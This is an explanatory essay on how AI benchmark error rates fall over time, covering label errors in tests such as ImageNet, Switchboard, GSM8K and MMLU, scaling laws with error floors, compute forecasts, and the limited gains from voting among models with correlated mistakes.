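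The evidence suggests that error on a long-lived test that accepts only one answer falls by about 0.2 to 0.7 orders of magnitude per decade. At the fastest rate, error falls fivefold in ten years and tenfold in about 14, while at the slowest rate a tenfold fall takes 50 years.

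## How much of the remaining error belongs to the test?

Faults in the test account for about half of the best system's measured error on Switchboard. On language tests, the share ranges from zero to more than 90%. With ImageNet's old labels, many right answers are scored as wrong and about as many real mistakes are scored as right, so correcting the labels barely changes the best classifier's score.

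### A formula for measured error

Let *q* be the share of reference labels that are wrong, and *e* the share of items that a system truly gets wrong. Suppose the two are independent, so that mislabeled items are no harder than the rest. Where the label is right, the test marks the system wrong only when it errs, which contributes (1 − *q*) × *e*. Where the label is wrong, the test marks almost every answer wrong, because a right answer doesn't match the label and a wrong one is unlikely to match it by luck. Adding the two gives:

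measured error ≈ *q* + (1 − *q*) × *e*

A realistic value for *q* is 6%, since Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 5.83% of ImageNet's validation labels were wrong. A system with a true error of 1% then has a measured error of 6% + 0.94 × 1%, or 6.94%. About 86% of its apparent mistakes come from wrong labels in the test.

| True error | Measured error when 6% of labels are wrong |
|---|---|
| 10% | 15.4% |
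| 1% | 6.94% |
| 0.1% | 6.09% |

True error falls a hundredfold in this table, but measured error falls only 2.5-fold.

The formula breaks down if a system has learned the labelers' mistakes. Let *r* be the share of mislabeled items on which the system gives the same wrong answer as the label and gets credit for it. The first term then shrinks:

measured error = *q* × (1 − *r*) + (1 − *q*) × *e*

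Here *e* is the system's error rate on correctly labeled items. If *q* is 6%, *e* is 1% and *r* is one half, the measured error is 3.94%, well below the supposed floor of 6%. The test's share of a published error rate therefore depends on *r* as well as *q*, and few audits measure *r*.

### Switchboard fits the simple formula

If the first formula holds, correcting the labels should lower every system's measured error by about the same number of percentage points. Results on Switchboard come close to this. Faria and colleagues hired a professional linguist to check the reference transcripts against the recordings. The linguist could consult transcripts from four commercial human transcription services but not the output of any speech recognizer. The researchers then rescored six systems, making one change at a time.

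| System | Original files | Newer official scoring rules | Corrected transcripts | All changes | Points removed by corrected transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM research system (2021) | 4.63% | 4.39% | 2.72% | 2.30% | 1.67 |
| Amazon | 8.25% | 8.05% | 5.65% | 5.01% | 2.40 |
| Microsoft | 8.62% | 7.95% | 6.08% | 4.50% | 1.87 |
| Open-source baseline | 10.18% | 9.92% | 8.15% | 6.43% | 1.77 |
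| Google | 11.10% | 10.86% | 8.65% | 6.42% | 2.21 |
| IBM Watson (older model) | 12.37% | 12.20% | 10.42% | 9.67% | 1.78 |

Correcting the transcripts lowered every system's error rate by between 1.7 and 2.4 points, even though the worst system made almost three times as many errors as the best.

For IBM's research system, the corrected transcripts account for 1.67 of the 2.33 points removed, or 72%. Fairer scoring accounts for the other 0.66. Some of that came from a newer official list of equivalent spellings, and most of the rest came from no longer penalizing systems for hesitations and listening noises such as "uh-huh".

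This split makes the original transcribers look less accurate than they were. The vast majority of the linguist's changes undid the work of a script that had expanded every contraction in the reference transcripts, turning "I'm" into "I am" whatever the speaker had said. Because those were formatting errors, words that the transcribers misheard must account for much less than 72%.

The old references also made the gap between good and bad systems look smaller. The older Watson model had 2.7 times the error of IBM's research system with the original files, and 4.2 times with all the corrections. The old references probably made historical progress look slower too. If corrected transcripts would have lowered the 2012 error rate from 14% to about 12%, then the fall to 2.6% by 2021 was about 0.74 orders of magnitude per decade instead of 0.57. This is a rough estimate, because nobody has rescored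 a system from 2012.

Error rates can also fall below those of human transcribers. Under the corrected scoring, the two human transcription services that separated the speakers had word error rates of 4.3% and 4.8%, about twice that of IBM's system. The linguist had consulted their transcripts, among others, which if anything should have lowered their measured error rates.

### ImageNet does not fit it

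In 2022, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed by hand every mistake a large Google transformer made on a version of ImageNet that accepts any correct label for an image. This version comes from the 2020 study of human accuracy and covers about 20,000 of the validation images. The transformer's top-1 error was 3.7% on this version, or 676 mistakes, compared with 10.5% on the ordinary test.

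A panel of five researchers reviewed the mistakes, argued about the hard ones and voted. For one photograph, the model had answered "taxi", though only the car's yellow paint suggested it. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background and searched for pictures of that city's taxis. The car and its license plate matched, so the model's answer was correct.

The panel upheld 378 of the 676 mistakes. In the other 298 cases (44%), the model was right, the answer was unclear or the reference label was faulty. Excluding those cases lowers the error rate from 3.7% to 2.1%.

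A second model, Greedy Soups, had 341 apparent mistakes on the revised labels. The panel had never assessed 198 of those answers. When it did, it decided that 92 were not mistakes, which left 249, an error rate of 1.4%. Even after one careful round of relabeling, more than a quarter of the next model's apparent mistakes were errors in the test.

The remaining mistakes were real, and the panel rated 41% of the transformer's and 36% of Greedy Soups' as major, meaning that a person who understood the classes would find them obviously wrong. In one major mistake, a model labeled pieces of dough as a jigsaw puzzle. A typical minor mistake was confusing the kuvasz with the Great Pyrenees, two breeds of large white dog. Major mistakes affected less than 1% of the images.

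Vasudevan and colleagues collected 68 images on which at least three of four strong models had made a major mistake. CoCa, the best ImageNet classifier of 2022, got 42 of them right, while most models from AlexNet to the ResNets got between 10 and 25. So models were still making fewer major mistakes even when the overall ImageNet score had almost stopped changing.

The researchers acknowledge that this kind of audit is biased. They reviewed only images that the models had apparently got wrong, which will almost always make a model look better. If a model repeated a wrong label, the test counted its answer as correct and nobody checked it.

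Volkov and colleagues avoided this in 2026 by relabeling all 50,000 validation images from scratch. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, twice the earlier estimate. That 12% includes 1,886 images with no valid class, which they leave out of their scores. Of the other 48,114 images, 4,150 (8.6%) had the wrong label.

By the simple formula, correcting those labels should have cut every good model's error by about eight points. But the accuracy of EVA-02, the best classifier they tested, rose only from 91.33% to 91.38%, a net gain of about 24 images. The table below splits the models' errors by whether the old label was right. The last two columns combine the published figures for images with one valid label and for images with several.

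| Model | Error on old labels | Error on new labels | Where the old label was right | Where the old label was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 (trained on ImageNet labels) | 8.7% | 8.6% | 3.2% | 66% |
| EfficientNet-L2 (trained on ImageNet labels) | 10.2% | 9.5% | 4.2% | 65% |
| SigLIP2-g (trained on captioned web images) | 13.3% | 11.0% | 6.4% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 (general model) | 27.5% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 56% |

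Scored against the new labels, EVA-02 misclassifies about 3% of the images whose old label was right and 66% of those whose old label was wrong. The wrongly labeled images account for about 2,750 of its roughly 4,150 errors, or two thirds.

The table also shows why EVA-02's score hardly moved. The model answered about 1,400 of the mislabeled images correctly, and the new labels changed these answers from errors to successes. But it must also have repeated the old, wrong label on at least 1,370 others, because about 43,940 of its answers matched the old labels and at most 42,570 of those were on correctly labeled images. Under the new labels, the repeated wrong answers counted as errors, so the two changes canceled out. In the second formula, *r* was at least a third.

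One explanation is that the mislabeled images are hard to identify. Volkov and colleagues show a sidewinder labeled as a Saharan horned viper. The two species evolved a similar appearance in different deserts, and the team identified the snake only by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. A good classifier could easily make the same mistake as the original labelers on such an image.

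The other explanation is that EVA-02 learned the labelers' habits from ImageNet's training images. The class "tiger cat", for example, contains striped house cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers. A model trained on these 1,000 or so images will apply the name as loosely as the labelers did.

Both explanations seem to be partly right. Every model, including GPT-5.4, does much worse on the mislabeled images, so these images must be harder. But in the table, GPT-5.4 makes six times as many errors as EVA-02 on images whose old label was right, and fewer on the mislabeled ones. If the mislabeled images were only harder, the best classifier should still make the fewest errors on them.

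A comparison of two models with similar error on the correctly labeled images supports the same conclusion. SigLIP, which learned from captioned web images, had 7.8% error on those images, and DINOv3, which learned from images without labels, had 7.2%. DINOv3, however, classifies an image by looking up the labels of the most similar stored images. On the mislabeled images, its error was 66%, compared with 59% for SigLIP.

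The comparison isn't perfectly fair to the ImageNet-trained models. While they worked, the annotators could see suggestions, first from a model similar to SigLIP and later from general models such as GPT-4o. These suggestions may have biased some of the new labels toward the answers that SigLIP and GPT-5.4 tend to give.

A cleaner experiment would correct the training labels and see whether a system improves. Nobody seems to have done this for ImageNet with labels of this quality, but Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) did it for language in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*. In word sense disambiguation, a system decides which dictionary sense of a word a sentence uses, such as whether "bank" means the side of a river or a business that lends money. They had recent language models relabel a standard training collection, then retrained three older systems on it without changing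 their design. All three scored several points higher on tests whose labels had not been changed. Bad training labels had therefore caused some of the errors that people had attributed to the systems.

The published ImageNet record has almost no room left to improve. A perfect system would disagree with the old label on at least 4,150 of the 50,000 images, so its measured error could not be below 8.3%. It would probably be higher, because when a picture contains several objects, the system would sometimes name a different one from the label. CoCa's 9.0% and BASIC-L's 8.9% are close to that limit. If the 6.4% reported for *OmniVec2* is accurate, that system must have matched hundreds of wrong labels. The record on the old labels is therefore weak evidence about progress in image recognition, whether it stays flat, as it has since 2021, or falls again.

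### Language tests range from clean to mostly faulty

Vendrow and colleagues tried to produce what they call platinum benchmarks, tests on which a perfect system would score 100%. They took a random sample of questions from each of 15 older tests, or every question if the test was small, and gave them to several leading models. For nearly all the tests, they then read every question that at least one model had missed. They corrected wrong reference answers and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. One removed question, from GSM8K, mentions ten cattle stalls in one sentence and twenty in the next.

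The table shows seven of the tests. The fifth column is the average for 24 models, and the last is for OpenAI's o1, which made the fewest errors overall.

| Test | Questions checked | Removed | Answers corrected | Share of models' errors caused by the test | o1's errors after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction puzzles | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 of 200 |
| MMLU high school mathematics | 270 | 2 | 0 | 5% | 1 of 268 |
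| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 0 | 10% | 5 of 195 |
| GSM8K | 300 | 26 | 1 | 48% | 2 of 274 |
| SVAMP (simple arithmetic problems) | 300 | 27 | 3 | 77% | 0 of 273 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 250 | 86 | 4 | 82% | 5 of 164 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine two articles) | 250 | 66 | 6 | 91% | 0 of 184 |

The logic puzzles had no faults because a program had generated them along with their answers. SQuAD 2.0 was among the worst, partly because of its deliberately unanswerable questions. Some question writers garbled an existing question instead of writing a new one, which produced questions such as "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?"

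GSM8K is another case where the number of faulty questions is a poor guide to how much error they add. Of the 300 questions sampled, 27 were faulty, so the simple formula would put the floor at 9%. But the average model made only 10.1 errors on the original 300 questions and 5.2 after the cleaning, so the faults accounted for about five errors. The model gave the reference answer to most of the faulty questions anyway, presumably because it read an ambiguous question the same way as its author. The faults added about 1.6 percentage points to measured error.

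The same uncertainty hangs over MMLU. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had people check 5,700 of its questions, 100 from each subject, and estimated that 6.49% of the test was faulty. The faults were very uneven, affecting 57% of the virology questions they analyzed. The best published error on MMLU is about 7%, so it is tempting to conclude that the models have practically finished the test. The answer depends on how often a model gives the reference answer to a faulty question:

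| Share of faulty questions on which the model matches the reference answer | True error implied by a measured error of 7% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 4.0% |
| 80% (roughly as on GSM8K) | 6.1% |

The best models' true error on MMLU could therefore be anywhere from under 1% to about 6%. Rescoring a current model on the corrected questions would narrow this range much more than the formula can.

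### The simple questions that models still miss

After the cleaning, o1 had missed 13 of the 2,752 text questions across 14 tests, an error rate of about 0.5%. Several of the questions that leading models missed were very easy. In one, a person stirs coffee with a pen, which turns out badly "because it got full of ink". When asked what got full of ink, most of the models answered "the pen".

Some failures followed a pattern. Three models, asked which of two events happened second, named the first event more than 85% of the time. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to round up the result of a division even when it was already a whole number. It correctly calculated that a school needed 737 buses, then added one more because there can't be a fraction of a bus. It did this more often when the right answer was close to being prime, and nobody has explained why.

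Those results are for models available in January 2025. Newer work suggests that error on questions this simple can be far lower, although it doesn't disappear. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) turned GSM8K problems into templates and varied the names and numbers to make about 100,000 versions of each. A program can compute every answer, so label errors are not a concern. The researchers tested three small models and took each model's most common answer over many attempts. Where failures were frequent enough to measure, error was mostly between 0.01% and 0.1%. On one template, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 0.061%, a difference too small for a test of a few hundred questions to detect.

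The failures clustered around particular numbers. On a problem about juggling, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came when two sevenths of the golf balls were blue. Qwen usually failed a problem about sweetened coffee when the recipe called for exactly one cup of water, because it needlessly converted the cup into teaspoons. These are faults in the models, and label noise would have hidden them in the original test. Each template is a single problem with different numbers, so an error rate of 0.03% on one of them is weak evidence of how a model will do on other kinds of problem.

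### Harder tests have more faults

Newer tests written by experts seem to have more faults than older ones. Fewer people can check a hard question, and none of them can do it quickly. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked dozens of physicists to examine the apparent errors of leading models on six physics tests.

On the three tests drawn from existing exercises and exams, the physicists attributed 148 of the 152 apparent errors they examined to the test or its scoring program. The scoring programs were often at fault. One gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written in the equivalent form √6P/18. After the corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy on one of these tests rose from 13% to 95%.

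Results on the expert-written tests are harder to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47% to 79% on the corrected test. However, the physicists examined only questions that the model had failed on every attempt in an earlier run, and they kept 116 of the 202 questions. Removing 86 failed questions would by itself raise a score of 47% to about 82%. The new score is therefore only as trustworthy as the experts' reasons for rejecting each question, and faulty questions that the model passed are still in the test.

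The official answers to CritPt, a set of research-level problems, are secret, so the physicists worked out their own. GPT-5.6 Sol matched these answers 83% of the time on 56 problems with their original wording, while Artificial Analysis had reported a score of 32% on the full set of 70. Most of the gap must come from how the two groups graded the answers. It is hard to say which grading is more accurate until someone compares the physicists' answers with the official ones.

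Faults can also raise a score. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a test in which models add features to real software. An automated review judged 27% of the 731 tasks broken, and a separate review by software engineers judged 34% broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its earlier advice to use the test.

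About 30% of the tasks are broken, but the best model passed 80.3% of all tasks, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks are too strict, for example by requiring a detail that the instructions never mention. Others are too lenient and accept an incomplete solution. The engineers named leniency as the main fault in about 9% of all tasks. The true success rate could therefore be higher or lower than 80.3%, and subtracting 30% from the error would make no sense.

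### Can better labels lower the floor?

MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, is the well-known test on which error has come closest to its floor. It has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. In 1998 Yann LeCun and colleagues reported an error of 0.95% for LeNet-5, an early convolutional network. Dan Cireșan, Ueli Meier and Jürgen Schmidhuber reached 0.23% in 2012 by averaging many networks. Vasudevan and colleagues note that many of the digits this system still got wrong were ambiguous. By 2020 another group had reported 0.09%, or nine of the 10,000 test images.

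Northcutt and colleagues found 15 wrong labels in the MNIST test set, so a system that read every digit correctly would have a measured error of 0.15%. The system with nine errors must have matched at least six of the wrong labels, so the fall below 0.15% does not show better reading of digits. Even with that fall included, error fell by about 0.47 orders of magnitude per decade over 22 years, which is within the range for the other long-lived tests.

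MNIST's error floor is about 55 times lower than ImageNet's, mainly because the task is clearer. MNIST has ten classes, each image contains one object, and anyone who can read can check a label. Most of the work on ImageNet went into deciding what the classes meant.

People can lower a test's error floor by finding and fixing plain mistakes, but the part caused by ambiguity is harder to remove. Philippov and colleagues had three professional dictionary editors review the most doubtful items in their word sense test. The editors' agreement was only 0.54, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Merging similar dictionary senses raised both the editors' agreement and the models' accuracy, but it lowered the floor by making the question easier. The alternative is to delete the ambiguous items, as Vendrow and colleagues did, but the cleaner test no longer shows how a system handles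 ambiguity.

Relabeling takes a lot of expert time because it needs people who are more accurate than the original labelers, and often more accurate than the models. The Switchboard corrections required a professional linguist and covered only 100 minutes of conversation. For SWE-Bench Pro, five engineers reviewed each of 286 suspicious tasks, for a total of about 1,400 reviews. The seven people who relabeled ImageNet kept finding cases that their instructions didn't cover, so they had to revise the instructions and recheck finished images. Even trained annotators made mistakes. On a set of difficult images where GPT-4o disagreed with them, they accepted its answer, or added it to their own, about half the time.

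Experts can use statistics to decide which questions to check. Good models should do better than weak ones on a sound question, so if they tend to miss one that weak models get right, the reference answer may be wrong. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) use this idea in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*. Their calculation takes about a minute for a test of 1,000 questions, and on nine tests up to 84% of the questions it flagged were faulty. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) report that 81% of the items flagged by a related method were mislabeled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others.

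Even a modest cleanup of a test can change how models rank. Truong and colleagues report that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on the original GSM8K sample and second from the top on the corrected one.

These methods work best on faults that make models disagree with the label or with one another. They are likely to miss items where every good model has learned the labelers' mistake, and ImageNet seems to contain many of these. Finding them requires checking every item, including those that all the models appear to get right.

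The checking must also become more reliable as systems improve. To measure a true error of 0.1% on ImageNet, a test would need far fewer than 50 wrong labels among its 50,000, and the original test has about 6,000 wrong labels. Generated problems like those of Kim and colleagues reach that standard with little effort, but only for tasks where a program can compute the right answer, which rules out most photographs and conversations.

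## What does it take to keep the error falling?

Each further halving of error usually takes several times as much training data or compute (the arithmetic done to train a model). By one well-known estimate, the factor for ImageNet is 500 or more. Better methods have offset a good part of that increase since 2012. Another way to reduce error is to have several models vote on each answer, but this helps much less than you would expect from simple probability because models tend to make the same mistakes.

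### A power law with a floor

Over the range that researchers have tested, error tends to follow a power law plus a constant:

error = floor + *a* × compute^(−*b*)

The floor is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, and wrong labels are one of its causes. The number *a* sets the overall level, and the exponent *b* sets how quickly the error falls as compute grows. If the floor is zero, halving the error takes 2^(1/*b*) times as much compute, whatever the starting error.

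| Exponent *b* | Compute to halve the error | Compute to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.35 | 7 times | 720 times |
| 1/9 (about 0.11) | 512 times | 1 billion times |
| 1/14 (about 0.07) | 16,384 times | 100 trillion times |

Suppose a model costs $1 million to train and *b* is 1/9. Halving its error would cost about $500 million, and halving it again would cost about $260 billion.

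A floor makes extra compute even less effective. Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision Transformers*, trained transformers with up to two billion parameters on up to three billion images, then trained them further on ImageNet. They measured compute in core-days, where one core-day is a day's work by one core of Google's TPUv3 chip. The curve that *Scaling Vision Transformers* gives for top-1 error has a floor of 9% and an exponent of 0.35:

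error = 0.09 + 0.26 × (core-days + 0.01)^(−0.35)

| Core-days | Error on the curve | Part above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.9% | 25.9 points |
| 10 | 20.6% | 11.6 points |
| 100 | 14.2% | 5.2 points |
| 1,000 | 11.3% | 2.3 points |
| 10,000 | 10.0% | 1.0 point |
| 100,000 (extrapolated) | 9.5% | 0.5 points |

Every tenfold increase in compute divides the error above the fitted floor by about 2.2, but the last tenfold increase lowers the published error by only half a percentage point. The floor is close to the 8.3% error that a perfect system would get because of ImageNet's wrong labels.

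Compute also has to grow together with data and model size. In tests by Zhai and colleagues with ten labeled examples per class, one fairly large model could not get below 27% error after pretraining on 30 million images, but it reached 19% with more images. The smallest models gained nothing from extra images.

Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had found similar curves for training data a few years earlier. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) cut large training sets into pieces, each about twice the size of the last, and searched for the model size that worked best on each. The experiments used about 50 years of computing time on graphics processors. With very little data, the models could only guess. With more data, error fell along a power law, and they expected it to level off eventually at a floor.

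| Task | Measure | Exponent | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Top-5 error | 0.488 | 4 times |
| ImageNet | Top-1 error | 0.309 | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | Wrong characters | 0.299 | 10 times |
| German–English translation | Wrong words or word pieces | 0.128 | about 220 times |
| Predicting the next word | Loss | 0.066 | about 39,000 times |

The loss in the last row is the logarithm of perplexity, so halving it is not the same as halving an error rate. Theory had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, and nobody could explain why the measured exponents were so much smaller. Changing a network's design lowered the whole curve but left its slope almost the same.

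In 2019 Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues extended the idea to model size. Rosenfeld's *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) describes how enlarging a model lowers its error along a power law until the error levels off at a point determined by the amount of training data.

### Predicting test scores from training loss

Developers train language models to reduce loss, and they can often predict a larger model's loss quite well. Predicting its exam score is harder. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data and found that scores closely followed a simple law in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

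The usual method predicts a model's accuracy on a task by putting its average loss into an S-shaped curve that runs from chance-level accuracy to a ceiling. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that this is too rigid because it assumes average loss is enough to predict accuracy on every task. A model might lower its average loss by getting better at common phrases while staying just as bad at arithmetic.

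*Capability Salience Vector* (2025) points out that models trained with the same compute on different data can perform differently on the same task. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review, cites a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that when the data stay the same, loss corresponds to ability even across models of different sizes and designs. A developer who keeps to one collection of data can therefore use loss to forecast test scores more reliably than an outsider who compares several companies' models.

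### A forecast from 2020

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) tried to estimate what further progress would require. They reviewed 1,058 papers on five tasks: classifying images, locating objects in images, answering questions, finding names in text, and translating. Most papers left out the details needed to calculate compute, so the estimates are based on far fewer models.

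They defined performance as one divided by the error rate and measured compute in two ways. The first was the number of operations needed to pass an image through the network once. Across 51 ImageNet models, this grew as the 9th power of performance (95% confidence interval for the exponent: 7 to 13.9), so halving the error would take about 500 times the compute. The second was the number of processors multiplied by their speed and the training time. This grew as about the 14th power of performance, so halving the error would take about 16,000 times the compute, but that estimate is based on only 13 models.

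For question answering on SQuAD 1.1, the exponent was 7.7, so halving the error would take about 200 times the compute. For the other three tasks, the exponent was around 50, which would make halving the error practically impossible.

In theory, error could fall with much less compute. Thompson and colleagues reason that error can fall at best in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of training examples, so halving it takes at least four times the data. If the network has to grow in step with the data, each example also takes four times the compute, and total compute rises 16-fold, which corresponds to an exponent of 4.

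Their projections for ImageNet were:

| Top-1 error | Compute (billions of operations) | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 11.5% (the best in 2020) | 10^14 | $1 million |
| 5% | 10^19 | $100 billion |
| 1% | 10^28 | $10^20 |

The last sum is about a million times the world's annual economic output. Thompson and colleagues meant the projections to show how much more efficient the methods would have to become.

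These projections depend heavily on the exponent and the type of curve. Cutting the error from 11.5% to 5%, a 2.3-fold reduction, takes about 100,000 times the compute with an exponent of 14 but 1,800 times with an exponent of 9. The lower exponent would reduce the cost from about $100 billion to about $2 billion. An exponential curve fitted the data about as well as the power law, and under that curve, reaching 1% error would take 10^120 billion operations.

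### How the forecast turned out

By 2022 the best ImageNet error was about 9%. Going from 11.5% to 9% should have taken 9 or 31 times as much compute, depending on which of the two exponents is used.

Better methods probably supplied much of that increase. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022), an Epoch AI study that extended Thompson's dataset, estimated that the compute needed for a given ImageNet accuracy halved every nine months. At that pace, the compute needed falls about sixfold in two years, so developers would have needed only 1.4 to 5 times as much actual compute. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months for the halving time.

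The hardware figures are consistent with a modest increase in compute, but they are too rough to prove it. The 2020 record came from a version of EfficientNet-L2 that trained on about 1,000 TPUv3 chips for six days. Each chip has two cores, so this was roughly 12,000 core-days. Zhai and colleagues, whose ViT-G/14 reached 9.55% error in 2021, say their largest compute budgets were more than 10,000 core-days. The forecast implied that reaching that error would take 5 to 14 times the compute used in 2020.

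An earlier paper, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), found slower gains in efficiency. Matching AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, which means the compute needed halved every 16 months. But AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target, and Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that harder targets give shorter halving times by this kind of measure. The halving time drops from about eight months for 60% accuracy to less than one month for 88%, because the older methods could hardly reach 88% with any amount of compute.

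Better methods account for a smaller share of later improvement than of earlier improvement. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute 71% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 to better methods and the rest to compute. From ResNeXt-101 to ViT-e, a later Google transformer, they attribute 30% to methods, 42% to compute and 28% to data.

Thompson and colleagues were therefore right that progress on ImageNet depended heavily on compute and that the next large reduction in error would be very expensive. In a side analysis, they also estimated that three years of improvement in methods was worth a tenfold increase in compute, which is close to Epoch's later figure. But their headline projections assumed that methods would not improve further.

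They also left out the floor, which can make the exponent look much higher than it is. On the curve from Zhai and colleagues, error falls from 14.2% to 10.0% as compute rises from 100 to 10,000 core-days. If we fit a power law without a floor to those two points, compute grows as the 13th power of performance. But halving the part of the error above the floor takes only seven times the compute, which corresponds to an exponent of about 3. The floor can't explain all of the difference, because many of the models in Thompson's data had errors well above it. Imprecise compute figures would also have made the fitted line too flat, and so the exponent too high.

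No widely accepted result has reached 5% on ImageNet, as the forecast implied, but wrong labels are now the main obstacle.

The forecast for finding names in text was less accurate. The shortfall on the CoNLL test fell from 6.5% to 5.4% by 2021. At an exponent of 50, that drop should have taken about 10,000 times as much compute, far more than any training run of the time used. The exponent came from only 13 models, and Thompson and colleagues underestimated the gains from better methods.

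### Why language tests fell faster

Error on the language exams fell much faster than error on ImageNet, although going by the exponents alone, language should have been the slowest area to improve. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) projected that language would need the most additional data.

This is partly because loss and exam error measure different things. When a model answers by picking the most probable of four options, raising the right option's probability doesn't reduce exam error until that option becomes the most probable. A small improvement in loss can therefore turn many wrong answers into right ones at about the same time. Error on the exams also started at 50% or more, so there were many wrong answers to correct.

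Companies also had more reason to spend on language models, because one model can serve many uses, and they could train it on far more text than any single benchmark provided. On ImageNet, by contrast, wrong labels left little room to reduce the error further.

Methods for training language models improved quickly too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell by a factor of about four to eight per year, with wide margins of error. These gains may depend on scale, in which case the developers with the biggest budgets benefited most. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that newer methods were only about 8 times as efficient as older recurrent networks at a very small scale, but estimated a gain of about 3,360 times for large models.

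### Better-chosen data and longer reasoning

A power law arises partly because new training examples become less useful. Once a network has learned from a million photographs, another random one will usually resemble something it has already seen. In 2022 Ben Sorscher and colleagues argued that developers could do better than a power law by discarding the redundant examples. In theory, error could fall exponentially with the amount of data kept, given a good enough way to rank examples. In their experiments on image tests, including ImageNet, error fell faster than a power law, but not across the many orders of magnitude that very low error rates would require.

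*Model Steering* (2025) tested a related method, in which a trained model guides the training of a new one. ImageNet error fell more steeply with compute than under ordinary training. The steeper slope may not last, because the experiments varied the number of training samples only eightfold and the fitted curve included no minimum error.

Longer reasoning uses extra compute when a model answers a question rather than during training. It more than halved one model's error on GPQA Diamond but raised another's. Its benefit may also have a limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave six leading models a budget of 16,000 reasoning tokens (words or pieces of words) per call, the amount at which accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks.

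### Voting, and why it disappoints

Suppose three systems each get 1% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote is wrong only if at least two of them are wrong:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

Tripling the cost would cut the error more than 30-fold, far more than it would under any power law in this section. With five such systems, the error would be about 0.001%.

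Real mistakes are not independent, which limits how much voting can reduce error. In the simplest form of voting, one model answers the same question many times and its most common answer is used. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites an experiment in which this raised accuracy on GSM8K by 17.9 percentage points. Voting works when the model usually reasons correctly and its mistakes lead to different wrong answers. But if the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 50% of the time, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) shows that accuracy levels off at the share of questions for which the model's most common answer is right.

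Using different models reduces error less than it would if their mistakes were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on MMLU. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On a second set of questions, mostly with ten options, 349 models were compared, and two models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

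Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. Faulty questions may be part of the reason. If two good models both give the right answer and the reference label is wrong, the test counts this as a shared mistake, and such cases make up a larger share of a good model's apparent errors than of a weaker model's.

A standard formula shows how much correlation reduces the value of extra votes. If *N* voters have an average correlation of *ρ* between their errors, they are worth roughly this many independent ones:

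effective votes = *N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models that judged the same 1,000 items. By the formula, they were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. If the three systems with 1% error were correlated this strongly, any two of them would both fail on about 0.4% of questions. The majority vote would be wrong at least that often, so voting would cut the error by at most a factor of 2.5.

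A vote among models can even do worse than the best model in it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the weaker models often outvoted the best one.

Choosing models that differ more helps a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared diverse groups of models with equally capable ordinary groups on ten tests. The diverse groups gave between 0.2 and 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions. The largest reduction was on Humanity's Last Exam, but on that test they also left more questions unanswered and gave slightly fewer right answers.

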